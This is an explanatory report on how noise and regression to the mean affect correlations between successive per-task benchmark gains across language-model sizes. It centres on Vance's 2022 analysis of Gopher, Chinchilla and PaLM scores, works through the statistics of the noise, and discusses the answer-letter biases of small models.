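# Regression to the mean in comparisons of AI benchmark gains across model sizes

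## Benchmark gains, noise and regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average, because chance helped make the first one unusual. It can affect repeated blood pressure readings, rankings of schools by improvement, and comparisons of language models. When a developer builds a larger version of a language model, scores rise a lot on some tests and hardly change on others. Analysts have asked whether the tests that improved most at one step in size also improve most at the next. Chance affects every score they use, which can hide a real pattern or create a false one.

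### Scores, sizes and gains

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing language models. Many benchmarks are divided into tasks, each a set of questions with its own score. One widely used example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Each of its 57 tasks covers a school or professional subject, such as US history, college mathematics or law. Students collected the questions by hand, largely from practice exams. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in every subject.

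The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Every MMLU question has four options, so the chance level, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, is about 25%. The commonsense test CommonsenseQA has five options and a chance level of 20%, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). Chance is often the floor, the lowest score a task allows in practice, and the ceiling is the highest. Scores near either end have little room to move, so some analysts convert an accuracy p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75.

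Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters averaged 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. The version with 175 billion averaged 43.9%, and its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

A task's gain is the larger model's score minus the smaller model's score on the same task. Three sizes of model give each task two successive gains, from small to middle and from middle to large, and the middle model's score enters both. To see whether the first gain predicts the second, an analyst plots a point for each task and computes the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A positive correlation means that tasks with above-average gains at the first step tend to have above-average gains at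 the second, while a negative one means that they tend to have below-average gains at the second. At zero, a straight line through the points doesn't help predict the second gain from the first. Some analysts report R² instead, which in this simple case is the square of the correlation and measures the share of the variation in one gain that the line accounts for. Squaring makes a weak relation look weaker (0.2 becomes 0.04). It also drops the sign, which is important here because R² alone can't show whether the relation is positive or negative.

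### Noise in a task score

An observed score has two parts:

observed score = true score + noise

The true score is what a model of a given size would average over many training runs and many samples of questions. Noise is the observed score minus the true score, and its variance is σ².

Some of the noise comes from the questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary stock of similar ones. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, even with the same model, and this variation is question-sampling noise. Its typical size is the standard error of the score. For n independent questions, each right or wrong, and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

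√(p(1−p)/n)

On a task of 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. About 95% of scores lie within two standard errors of the expected score, so guessing can easily produce any score from 17% to 33%.

| Questions in the task | Standard error at 25% accuracy | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
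| 20 | 9.7 points | 11.2 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,534 | 1.1 points | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

The bottom row is the number of questions in MMLU's largest task, as counted by a commenter on Alyssa Vance's post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022). The same commenter put many of the other tasks at around 100 questions, so the noise differs by a factor of about four between tasks in the same benchmark. The formula can also underestimate the noise, because it assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was about three times what the formula gives.

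A gain contains the noise of two scores. If the two are independent, their variances add, and two guessing models on a 100-question task give a gain with a standard error of 6.1 points. The standard error is often smaller because both models answer the same questions. If a task happens to have easy questions, both scores rise, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. Miller shows that this reduces the noise to the extent that the two models tend to miss the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and offers the rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a difference is about that of a single score. Near the floor, this reduction mostly disappears because two guessing models don't tend to miss the same questions.

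The remaining noise comes from the models. Run-to-run noise is the variation in answers between two training runs of the same design, or between two nearby checkpoints (saved states from a single run). Wang includes it in prediction noise, which also covers the random choice of words when a model writes its answer. In comparisons between two models, prediction noise was typically larger than question-sampling noise. It is less clear how far this applies to MMLU, because Hendrycks and colleagues took the option the model gave the highest probability, which removes the random choice of words and leaves the differences between training runs.

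Their own results suggest that those differences can be large. Averaged over the social science subjects, GPT-3 scored 30.9% at 2.7 billion parameters, 21.6% at 6.7 billion and 25.6% at 13 billion. MMLU sorts its subjects into four such groups, averaging about 3,500 test questions each, so question sampling should move a guesser's score by less than one point and cannot explain the nine-point fall between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. A commenter on Vance's post remarked that the outputs of small models can be arbitrary without being random. For instance, a model that cannot answer any of the questions may pick one letter more often than the others, and its score then depends on how often that letter is correct. Another training run might produce a model that picks a different letter more often.

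Researchers have long known how to compute error bars but mostly leave them out. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for computing them, a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

### Galton's heights

The name "regression" comes from Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which compared the heights of some 930 adult children with those of their 205 sets of parents. Galton multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. Children deviated from it, on average, by two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did, so if the mid-parent height was three inches above the average, the children were about two inches above it.

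Galton thought heredity explained this, because a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average is that of the whole population. But he also found that the mid-parent of an unusually tall man deviates from the average only one-third as much as the man himself, and heredity cannot explain that, since parents do not inherit from their children. Senn (2011) concludes in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* that the phenomenon is statistical and has nothing to do with genetics. When two measurements are linearly related with a correlation below 1, the best prediction of one from the other is closer to the average, in standard deviations, than the value used to predict it. Multiplying Galton's two fractions gives R², here 2/9, so the correlation is about 0.47.

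Task scores also regress to the mean. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 four-option questions and gets 35% right. Its expected score on 100 new questions is 25%, even though the model has not changed.

### Selection and shared scores

Regression to the mean affects comparisons of gains in two ways, and people who have only one of them in mind tend to misunderstand each other.

Regression to the mean can arise through selection, when someone picks items because their scores are extreme and then measures them again. Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 on both. On the first occasion, 285 people exceeded 95, a common threshold for high blood pressure, and a clinic would have called back only those people. Their average was more than two points lower on the second occasion. The clinic's data would not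 have included the people whose pressure had risen past the threshold in the meantime, so the group would have seemed to improve.

The noisiest items in a ranking are the most likely to be extreme. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found that the smallest tenth of elementary schools in North Carolina were 23 times as likely as the largest tenth to win a state award for the 25 biggest gains, although average gains hardly differed by size. In Massachusetts in 1999, a newspaper wrote at length about the teaching methods in Provincetown, which had the most improved results in the state. Only 22 students there had taken the test. A ranking of benchmark tasks by gain has the same weakness, because tasks with few questions will be overrepresented at both ends.

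Regression to the mean can also appear without selection, when an analyst correlates two gains that share a noisy score. For example, a task might have true scores of 30%, 40% and 50% at three model sizes, so that both true gains are 10 points. If noise raises the middle score by 5 points, the observed gains become 15 and 5 points. If noise lowers it by 5 points, they become 5 and 15. Noise in the middle score therefore moves the two gains in opposite directions, which pulls their correlation over many tasks below zero.

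Kane and Staiger measured this effect by correlating the change in each North Carolina school's fourth-grade mathematics score from one year to the next with the change in the following year. They did not select schools for extreme results. If the scores were only independent noise, the correlation would be −0.5. They found −0.37 for scores and −0.45 for a measure of how much the same pupils had learned since the previous grade. Dividing these by −0.5, they estimated that 74% and 90% of the variation in yearly changes, respectively, was temporary.

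The correlation is different when the two changes share no score. Linn and Haug (2002) studied four years of fourth-grade reading tests in Colorado and found a correlation close to zero between schools' gains from the first year to the second and their gains from the third to the fourth. The difference is in the direction expected under the shared-score explanation, but this is not a clean test because the state and subject also differ and a year lies between the two gains. The result also gives no sign that schools that improved early kept improving faster than the rest.

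The same error can arise when an analyst compares a starting score with the change that follows. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects ...*, a paper on brain stimulation, generated random "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary people. The two sets of scores were unrelated (correlation −0.04), yet the correlation between the "before" score and the change was −0.67. Lega and colleagues call this mathematical coupling and treat regression to the mean as a separate bias due to measurement error. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood-pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked better in patients with very high readings, but the relation disappeared under a suitable analysis.

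Schools are an imperfect analogy for benchmarks. A school tests a new group of pupils each year, whereas language models of three sizes usually answer the same questions, so the question-sampling noise that the models share cancels out of both gains. Run-to-run noise and any question-sampling noise that the models do not share remain.

One commenter on Vance's post objected that regression to the mean should appear only if someone had chosen the tasks for their large early gains. The commenter is right about selection, but a correlation over every task in a benchmark can still turn negative, because the middle model's score is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second.

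Analysts hope to find persistence, a positive correlation ρ between tasks' true gains at one step in model size and at the next. But they can only observe noisy gains, and both gains are calculated from the same middle model's score, whose noise pulls the observed correlation down. Vance had expected easy tasks to keep improving quickly and hard ones slowly, but found correlations of about zero. Either scaling is unpredictable task by task, or the comparison is faulty.

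## The 2022 comparison of Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

Vance published *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* on the online forum LessWrong in May 2022. Researchers already had scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's average error falls as it grows, but new models' abilities had still been surprising people. Vance wondered whether forecasters could also predict performance on single tasks. They would plot a task's scores against model size and extend the curve to estimate the size at which a model would match human performance. As a first test, she checked whether the tasks that gained most at one step in size also gained most at the next. She found no such pattern in any of the comparisons she first published.

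### Where the scores came from

Vance copied task scores from DeepMind and Google papers into a spreadsheet, which she later shared, and fitted straight lines to the gains. She did not train any models herself.

The largest set of scores came from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained six models at DeepMind with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters, and called the largest one Gopher. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same collection of text, so the differences between the models come mainly from size and the extra computation it requires.

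The team tested the models on MMLU and on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark of more than 160 tasks. All 62 are in English and multiple-choice, with 2 to 34 options, so the chance level differs a lot between tasks. Five worked examples preceded each question on both benchmarks, and the option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

| Parameters | MMLU overall | BIG-bench overall |
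|---|---|---|
| 417 million | 25.7% | 36.8% |
| 1.4 billion | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| 7.1 billion | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 60.0% | 54.0% |

On MMLU, the three smaller models stayed close to the chance level of 25%, and nearly all of the improvement came with the last increase in size. Accuracy then rose from 27% to 83% in marketing, but only from 23.0% to 23.7% in high school mathematics. Rae and colleagues found some of the largest benefits of scale in medicine, science and the humanities, and smaller ones in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. Vance was asking whether the earlier gains predicted how much each task would improve with the last increase.

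Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, is smaller than Gopher. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used the same amount of computation as for Gopher to train Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, scoring higher on 51 tasks and lower on four. On BIG-bench the average rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. The comparison therefore measures the effect of more training text, not of more parameters. The team also changed how the model splits text into tokens, which they found particularly helpful for representing mathematics and chemistry. A task could gain from that change regardless of how much it had gained from increases in model size.

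The other family of models was Google's PaLM, with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google did not seem to have published PaLM's full BIG-bench results, so Vance compared the three PaLM models with one another instead of directly with Gopher or Chinchilla.

### Five comparisons

| First gain | Second gain | Tasks | Vance's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to 7 billion | 7 billion to Gopher | BIG-bench | No correlation |
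| Small model to 7 billion | 7 billion to Gopher | MMLU | No correlation |
| Up to Gopher | Gopher to Chinchilla | Tasks both models took | No correlation |
| PaLM 8 to 62 billion | PaLM 62 to 540 billion | BIG-bench | R² = 0.04 |
| PaLM 8 to 62 billion | PaLM 62 to 540 billion | About 30 language tasks | No correlation |

Readers can check the first two rows against the scores that Rae and colleagues published. With the 417-million-parameter model as the small one, the correlation is about 0.17 on BIG-bench and −0.04 on MMLU. Some MMLU tasks that gained similar amounts between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters gained very different amounts at the next step. College biology and high school physics both gained nothing at the first step, but college biology then gained 44 points and high school physics 6. High school government and politics gained 19 points at the first step and machine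 learning gained 16, both among the largest early gains. They then gained 45 and 3 points, respectively.

Calling some of these results "zero" is imprecise. An R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2. With about 60 independent tasks, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.13, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero in Vance's data. With 30 tasks, the standard error is close to 0.19. The comparisons do rule out a strong relation between the observed gains, which is enough to reject the simplest kind of forecast, that the tasks that improved fastest last time will do so again.

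### Vance's argument

Vance had expected a positive correlation, because tasks that are easy for language models should improve quickly at every step and hard ones slowly. She also considered that if all tasks were about equally difficult but training runs varied, noise in the middle model's score would produce a negative correlation, but she didn't see one either.

The two effects could offset each other. Vance considered this, but it seemed to her "unlikely that they would exactly cancel every time". This is the central step in her argument, because without it a correlation of zero could be the sum of a real pattern and a statistical artefact.

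Having set cancellation aside, she suggested that task performance might behave like a stock market index, which tends to rise over the years although each movement is unpredictable. She called this a submartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never below its present one. She also compared task performance to company profits. According to the research she had in mind, some companies grow faster than others, but fast recent growth doesn't help to predict a company's future growth. She offered both comparisons tentatively and said she was not sure how to interpret the results.

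The words "every time" make the evidence sound broader than it is. Vance's five plots came from two families of models plus Chinchilla. The two Gopher comparisons use the same models as each other, as do the two PaLM comparisons. The Chinchilla comparison reuses Gopher's scores, with Gopher as the middle model.

### Objections to the data

In a long discussion of the post, several readers reanalysed the spreadsheet, and many of them began with the noise in individual tasks. One commenter pointed out that Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against drawing conclusions from individual MMLU tasks and recommended the four broad subject groups instead. Those groups are much less noisy, but they can't replace the tasks here because a correlation over four points would mean very little.

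Two BIG-bench tasks, GRE reading comprehension and novel concepts, show how serious the problem can be. All their published Gopher-family scores are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that each task had only 22 questions. With 22 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of almost 11 points. Scores on both tasks rose 23 points between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters. At the next model size, novel concepts rose another 23 points, while GRE reading comprehension fell 23, back to where it had started. The novel concepts result looks like steady progress, and the GRE result looks like a lucky score at 7.1 billion parameters, but there are too few questions to be confident in either interpretation.

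Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, raised several objections. He thought the lack of a pattern was unsurprising because comparisons of single models on single tasks are so noisy, both from the sampling of questions and from variation between runs.

Gwern also objected that Vance had only one case, not 62 (one for each task), because every point in a plot came from the same few models. Splitting the tasks into individual questions would turn 62 points into many thousands without adding information about other models. Vance replied that the division into tasks was far from arbitrary, since questions within a task resemble one another much more than questions chosen at random. For example, one BIG-bench task is to judge whether a sentence describes a cause or a mere correlation, and another is to do small sums.

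Her reply is a good reason to use tasks as the points in a plot, but it doesn't answer the objection about models. DeepMind's table has one model at each size. If the 7.1-billion-parameter model happened to be weak at a skill that ten tasks share, all ten would show a small first gain and a large second one. Then the tasks would not be independent, and the standard error of 0.13 would be too small.

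Gwern also objected that two models differing tenfold in size are too close together to reveal much, because performance tends to change with the logarithm of size. This applies most clearly to PaLM, where each step is slightly less than tenfold. Gopher's steps are wider, at about 17-fold and 39-fold, but on MMLU the first falls almost entirely in the range where the models scored near chance. Gwern preferred to follow the prediction error of many models over several orders of magnitude in size, which gives a smoother trend but does not show which tasks will improve.

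The guessing is a serious problem for the MMLU comparison. One commenter tried to predict the large model's accuracy on each MMLU task from the accuracies of three smaller models. The three together explained 8% of the variance, and the second-largest model alone explained 7%. But the smaller models were scoring at about chance level, so it is unsurprising that their scores predicted so little. The commenter noticed this after first taking the result as support for Vance. The method does have an advantage over hers, because it predicts a score instead of a gain and so keeps the middle model's noise from entering both sides of the comparison.

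Vance had some evidence that the smaller models were doing more than guessing. The log-odds scores of the 400-million and 7-billion models differed far more than chance would explain (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷). But that result concerns the average gain, and a correlation between gains depends on how individual tasks differ from the average. If every task had truly gained four points at the first step, the test could still have been significant, and the differences between the observed gains would have been only noise. In the published MMLU table, the first gains have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Two guessing models would produce almost exactly that on tasks of 100 questions, although many MMLU tasks are longer and should vary less. The second gains have a standard deviation of about 16 points, too much for question-sampling noise to explain.

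### Changing the scale

Several readers suspected that using percentages obscured a pattern. Gwern argued that percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%, where he expected many scores to lie, and that the starting level often reflects only the number of answer options. Vance converted the Gopher scores to log-odds and still found a correlation of about zero.

For MMLU she also tried to remove the floor. Subtracting the full chance level of 25% would have left many tasks with negative scores, for which log-odds are undefined, so she subtracted 14%, which she reported as the lowest score of any model on any task. The correlation was again zero. She did not think the ceiling mattered much either, because the highest score was 96% and few scores exceeded 90%.

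The results for PaLM were less clear. One commenter thought its gains looked positively correlated, especially in log-odds or error rates. Another calculated log-odds for the language tasks using a more realistic range of 13% to 95% instead of 0% to 100%. This improved the predictions a little, but the commenter still found them "confusingly low". The choice of scale seems to matter somewhat, but nobody in the discussion found one that showed a strong relation at the larger sizes.

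Others doubted that a straight line was appropriate on any scale, because scores may follow an S-shaped curve that rises at a different model size for each task. Such curves could produce correlations near zero even without noise.

### Noise and a correlation of zero

Vance answered most of the objections about noise by pointing out that successive gains share the middle model's score, so very noisy data would have given her negative correlations. She supported this with a small simulation of 60 tasks. Gwern had described the usual case, in which measurement error moves a correlation towards zero.

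Her third edit to the post reported a case in which this seemed to happen. A reader named Tamay had compared gains among only the smallest Gopher models, and found a negative correlation between the gains up to 1.4 billion parameters and the gains from there to 7.1 billion. A typical example is the MMLU task on high school statistics, where the three models scored 38%, 26% and 47%. Vance suggested that scale might not help at all when models are so small, in which case the differences between them would be noise and one should expect regression to the mean. She thought the contrast with the larger models suggested that noise was not behind the zeros. A commenter answered that regression to the mean need not dominate the step from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters, because the jump in ability there was much larger than the noise.

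Another commenter accepted Vance's premise but concluded, contrary to her, that past gains did have some predictive value. If gains were all noise, the commenter reasoned, her method would produce negative correlations. She mostly found values near zero or slightly above it, so there had to be enough real persistence to offset the noise. The same reasoning weakens the comparison with company profits. If a task's true gains were unrelated from one step to the next, any noise in the middle score would still pull the observed correlation below zero, so the observed correlation would be zero only if the noise were negligible.

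The commenter added that the balance between signal and noise should vary, because tasks with fewer questions have more noise, and the signal is weaker when the increase in model size is smaller or when models improve very gradually on the task. Vance's comparisons differed in all of these respects, and she had found it hard to believe that persistence and noise would happen to offset each other under such different conditions.

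## Why the smallest Gopher models gave a negative correlation

That is harder to believe if persistence and noise must match closely for a plot of 60 tasks to look flat. A short derivation shows how close the match must be, and why the one clearly negative correlation came from the smallest models.

### Deriving the correlation

Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be a task's observed scores with the small, middle and large model, T₁ and T₂ its true gains, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ the noise in the three scores. The observed gains are

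y₂ − y₁ = T₁ + e₂ − e₁

y₃ − y₂ = T₂ + e₃ − e₂

The middle model's noise, e₂, appears in both lines with opposite signs. The next step is to find the covariance of the two gains, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose that the noise in each score is independent of the noise in the other scores and of the true gains. Then almost all the products average out to zero. The only ones left are T₁ times T₂ and e₂ times −e₂, so

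covariance of observed gains = covariance of true gains − σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the middle score. Noise in the other two scores does not affect the covariance, but it does make the gains vary more. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so this extra variation shrinks it.

The formula is simplest when the noise has the same variance σ² at all three sizes and the true gains have the same variance τ² at both steps. The true gains then have a covariance of ρτ², each observed gain has a variance of τ² + 2σ², and the expected correlation is

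r = (ρτ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The 2σ² in this formula's denominator produces the shrinkage towards zero that Gwern described, and it would be there even if the two gains shared no score. The −σ² in the numerator produces the negative correlation that Vance expected from noisy data.

If every task truly gains the same amount, τ² is zero and r is −σ²/(2σ²), or −1/2. Kane and Staiger used the same value for school scores consisting only of independent noise. It also follows from a standard result about time series. The lecture notes *Handout 04 Stationarity ch 11* consider a series in which each value is a new random shock plus α times the previous shock. The variance is (1 + α²)σ² and the covariance between neighbouring values is ασ². Successive changes in pure noise correspond to α = −1, which again gives a correlation of −1/2. Vance illustrated this case in her third edit by drawing random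 numbers from a single normal distribution, treating them as separate runs of a model and plotting the changes between them.

The negative correlation can also be explained without algebra. If three scores are independent draws from the same distribution, the middle-sized model's score is equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or the one in between. Two times out of three it is the highest or the lowest, so one gain is positive and the other negative.

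If the true gains differ between tasks but are uncorrelated from one step to the next (ρ = 0), r lies between −1/2 and 0. It is −1/3 when τ equals σ, and it approaches zero as the true gains become more varied. With noise present, r is exactly zero only if the true gains are positively correlated from one step to the next, with ρτ² equal to σ².

### How exact the cancellation has to be

Vance was right that an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but 60 tasks can't show whether a correlation is exactly zero. The standard error is about 0.13, so any correlation within about ±0.26 is hard to distinguish from zero.

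The table below shows the expected correlation for different ratios of true variation to noise. These values were calculated from the formula for this report and are not results from Vance's post.

| τ²/σ² | No persistence (ρ = 0) | Some persistence (ρ = 0.5) | Full persistence (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | −0.42 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
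| 5 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 10 | −0.08 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

With full persistence, the expected correlation stays within ±0.25 for any ratio from 0.4 to 2. For guessing models on tasks of 100 questions, where σ is about 4.3 points, the standard deviation of true gains across tasks could be anywhere from 2.7 to 6.1 points. With ρ = 0.5, the range of ratios is wider, from about 0.67 to 6. The plot can therefore look flat even when the effects of persistence and noise are not closely matched.

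The row for a ratio of 2 is the hardest to interpret. The expected correlation is −0.25 if early gains have no bearing on later ones and +0.25 if they predict them perfectly. With sixty tasks, it is often impossible to distinguish either from zero, so a correlation near zero is only weak evidence for or against persistence. The correlation will also be close to zero if true gains are unrelated but vary enough to swamp the noise. This doesn't require persistence to offset the negative correlation caused by noise.

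In the comments on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance described simulating the same relationship with 60 tasks, varying the ratio between the variance in how well tasks scale and the noise in each score. She reported that a lot of noise made the correlation negative and that it was "pretty unusual to get exactly zero". If each simulated task scaled equally well at both steps, her simulation corresponds to the full-persistence column of the table, and her result agrees with it. But how often the correlation came close enough to zero to look like her real plots is more relevant than how often it was exactly zero.

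Whether Vance's suspicion of a coincidence is reasonable depends on which ratios seem plausible beforehand. If the ratio could be anything from 0.01 to 100, with each tenfold range equally likely, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of falling between 0.4 and 2, and the suspicion would be reasonable. It is less reasonable if true gains typically differ between tasks by a few points and the noise is also a few points, as seems likely for many benchmark tasks.

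Her argument is also stronger for several comparisons than for one. If the ratio were at either end of the range from 0.4 to 2, a single plot would show a correlation outside ±0.26 about half the time, so a series of flat plots would suggest ratios nearer the middle. It is hard to say how much stronger the argument gets, because her five plots reused many of the same models and scores.

### The smallest models on MMLU

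The formula can be checked against real models with the MMLU scores that Rae and colleagues published for 57 tasks. The correlations below are original calculations from those scores.

| Models (parameters) | Standard deviation of first gain | Standard deviation of second gain | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion | 6.4 points | 7.6 points | −0.65 |
| 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion, 280 billion | 7.6 points | 15.9 points | −0.12 |
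| 417 million, 7.1 billion, 280 billion | 6.0 points | 15.9 points | −0.04 |

The correlation for the three smallest models is −0.65, lower than the −0.5 expected from pure noise. But with 57 tasks, the standard error around −0.5 is about 0.1, so the difference could easily be chance. The signs of the gains are also consistent with pure noise. Excluding five tasks with a gain of exactly zero at one of the steps, scores on 36 of the remaining 52 (69%) rose at one step and fell at the other, and pure noise would give about two-thirds.

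Tamay, who first noticed the negative correlation, measured gains as reductions in the logarithm of the error rate, then found a similar correlation using percentage points. Another commenter asked how much of the correlation was due to one outlying task. On MMLU, the correlation is still −0.57 without human aging and high school statistics, the two tasks with the largest gains between 1.4 and 7.1 billion parameters, so a few outliers don't explain it.

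A few tasks show why the correlation was negative. The question counts for these tasks come from EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a program that tests language models.

| Task | Questions | 417 million | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aging | 223 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.2% |
| Virology | 166 | 28.9% | 18.7% | 34.3% |
| High school microeconomics | 238 | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.9% |
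| Security studies | 245 | 20.8% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| High school statistics | 216 | 38.4% | 25.5% | 47.2% |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 26.7% | 27.6% | 28.5% |

In human aging, the middle model scored very low, so a loss of 9 points was followed by a gain of 25. If that model had scored 25%, the gains would have been about 4 and 12 points. In high school microeconomics, the middle model did unusually well, so a gain of 12 points was followed by a loss of 9. These tasks have some of the largest swings in the benchmark, and the swings in a typical task were smaller. In professional law, which has by far the most questions, scores rose 0.9 points at each step.

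### Noise from favourite letters

Some of these scores are too extreme to come from blind guessing. On 223 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 2.9 points, so 12.1% is more than four standard errors below chance. The 47.2% in high school statistics is more than seven standard errors above chance. Across all 57 tasks, guessing on the listed numbers of questions should give a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The three smallest models' scores have standard deviations of 4.5, 5.0 and 5.3 points.

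Ignorance can't explain a score of 12%, because a model that knows nothing should still get about a quarter of the answers right. A more likely cause is a preference for certain answer letters. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found 17 models that answered only A when judged by the probabilities they assigned to the options. When the researchers shuffled the options for 13 models, 11 followed the letter A rather than the content of the option.

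A model's preference for one answer letter adds noise only when a task's correct answers are distributed unevenly among the letters. If A is correct for 15% of the questions and D for 40%, a model that knows nothing could score 15% by always answering A or 40% by always answering D. If the correct answers are randomly distributed, a model that always answers A has the same expected score and standard error as one that guesses.

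Preferences for particular answer letters can change a lot between model sizes. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) counted the letters that Meta's Llama 2 models chose on MMLU, where each letter is correct for between 23% and 27% of the questions. The 7-billion-parameter version chose A for 48% of them and D for only 3%, while the 13-billion version chose A for 11% and B for 44%. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found no consistent pattern among sizes of the same family trained on the same data. If the Gopher models behaved similarly, a task's score could rise or fall by many points between two sizes just because the letter chosen most often had changed. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published which letters the Gopher models chose.

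It would also make the tasks less independent than the standard errors assume. The same study found that a model's letter preferences are moderately similar across subjects. A change in the preferred letter would therefore raise scores on all the tasks where the new letter is often correct and lower them where it is rarely correct. This gives some support to Gwern's complaint that 62 tasks taken by the same few models are not 62 separate observations.

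### Why the negative correlation fades at the larger step

The increases in model size were very uneven. The number of parameters grew by a factor of 3.4 from 417 million to 1.4 billion, by 5.1 from there to 7.1 billion, and by 39 from there to Gopher. With a larger increase in size, true gains can differ more between tasks, but the noise in each score does not grow much.

On tests with four options, the scores in the small steps were also almost all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on RACE-h, a reading comprehension test taken from school exams, went from 27.2% to 26.0% to 30.6%, then jumped to 71.6% with Gopher. Vance's suggestion that scale might not help at all when models are so small is true of some tests but not of others. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the same four models scored 51.9%, 62.1%, 68.5% and 74.5%, so the small models were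 improving with size even though their scores on four-option tests barely showed it.

When τ differs between the two steps, the formula becomes

r = (ρτ₁τ₂ − σ²) / √((τ₁² + 2σ²)(τ₂² + 2σ²))

Suppose the first gain is all noise (τ₁ = 0) and σ is 4.3 points. If the second gain is also all noise, r is −0.5. If the true gains at the second step have a standard deviation of 10 points, r is only −0.26. The covariance is the same in both cases, but variation in the true gains adds to the variance of the second gain, so the middle model's noise accounts for a smaller share of it. The correlation is therefore still slightly negative when the first gain is random and the large model is really learning. One commenter reasoned that it should be zero in that case, which would be true if the two gains did not share the middle model's score.

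For MMLU, the second gain has an observed standard deviation of 15.9 points, and the same assumptions give an expected correlation of about −0.19. The actual correlations are −0.12 and −0.04, depending on which small model is used. With a standard error of 0.13, both are compatible with −0.19 and with zero. These results can therefore be explained without strong persistence cancelling the effect of noise. The early gains may have contained too little real information to predict the later ones, whether or not true gains persist.

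Vance took the contrast between the small and large models as a sign that noise did not cause the zeros. But constant noise can produce that contrast even when tasks scale in a perfectly predictable way. In a simple example, each task improves by its own fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in size, these rates have a standard deviation of 5 points across tasks, and σ is again 4.3 points. The expected correlation is then −0.20 for the three smallest Gopher sizes and +0.14 for the three largest. The sign changes only because the last step is so much larger. Real MMLU scores didn't rise at a steady rate, so the example doesn't describe what the models did, but it shows that a change of sign is not enough to rule out noise.

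### When models share their noise

The derivation assumed that the noise in the three scores was independent. But the models all answered the same questions, so their scores may share some question-sampling noise, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from another to get a gain.

If the noise in any two of the scores has covariance c, the formula holds with σ² − c in place of σ². Pure noise still gives −1/2, since the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. When tasks also differ in their true gains, a positive c makes the correlation less negative. Wang's rule of thumb, that the standard error of a difference is about that of a single score, implies that models share about half of the noise variance. In the example with a first gain of pure noise and a second with a standard deviation of 10 points, sharing that much noise would change the expected correlation from −0.26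 to −0.20.

Models that score near chance probably share much less of the noise in their task scores. Across the MMLU tasks, the correlation between the scores of the 417-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models is only 0.09, and between those of the 1.4-billion and 7.1-billion-parameter models it is −0.07. Lasting differences in how hard the tasks were for small models would also raise these correlations, so there seems to have been little shared noise and little lasting difference in difficulty.

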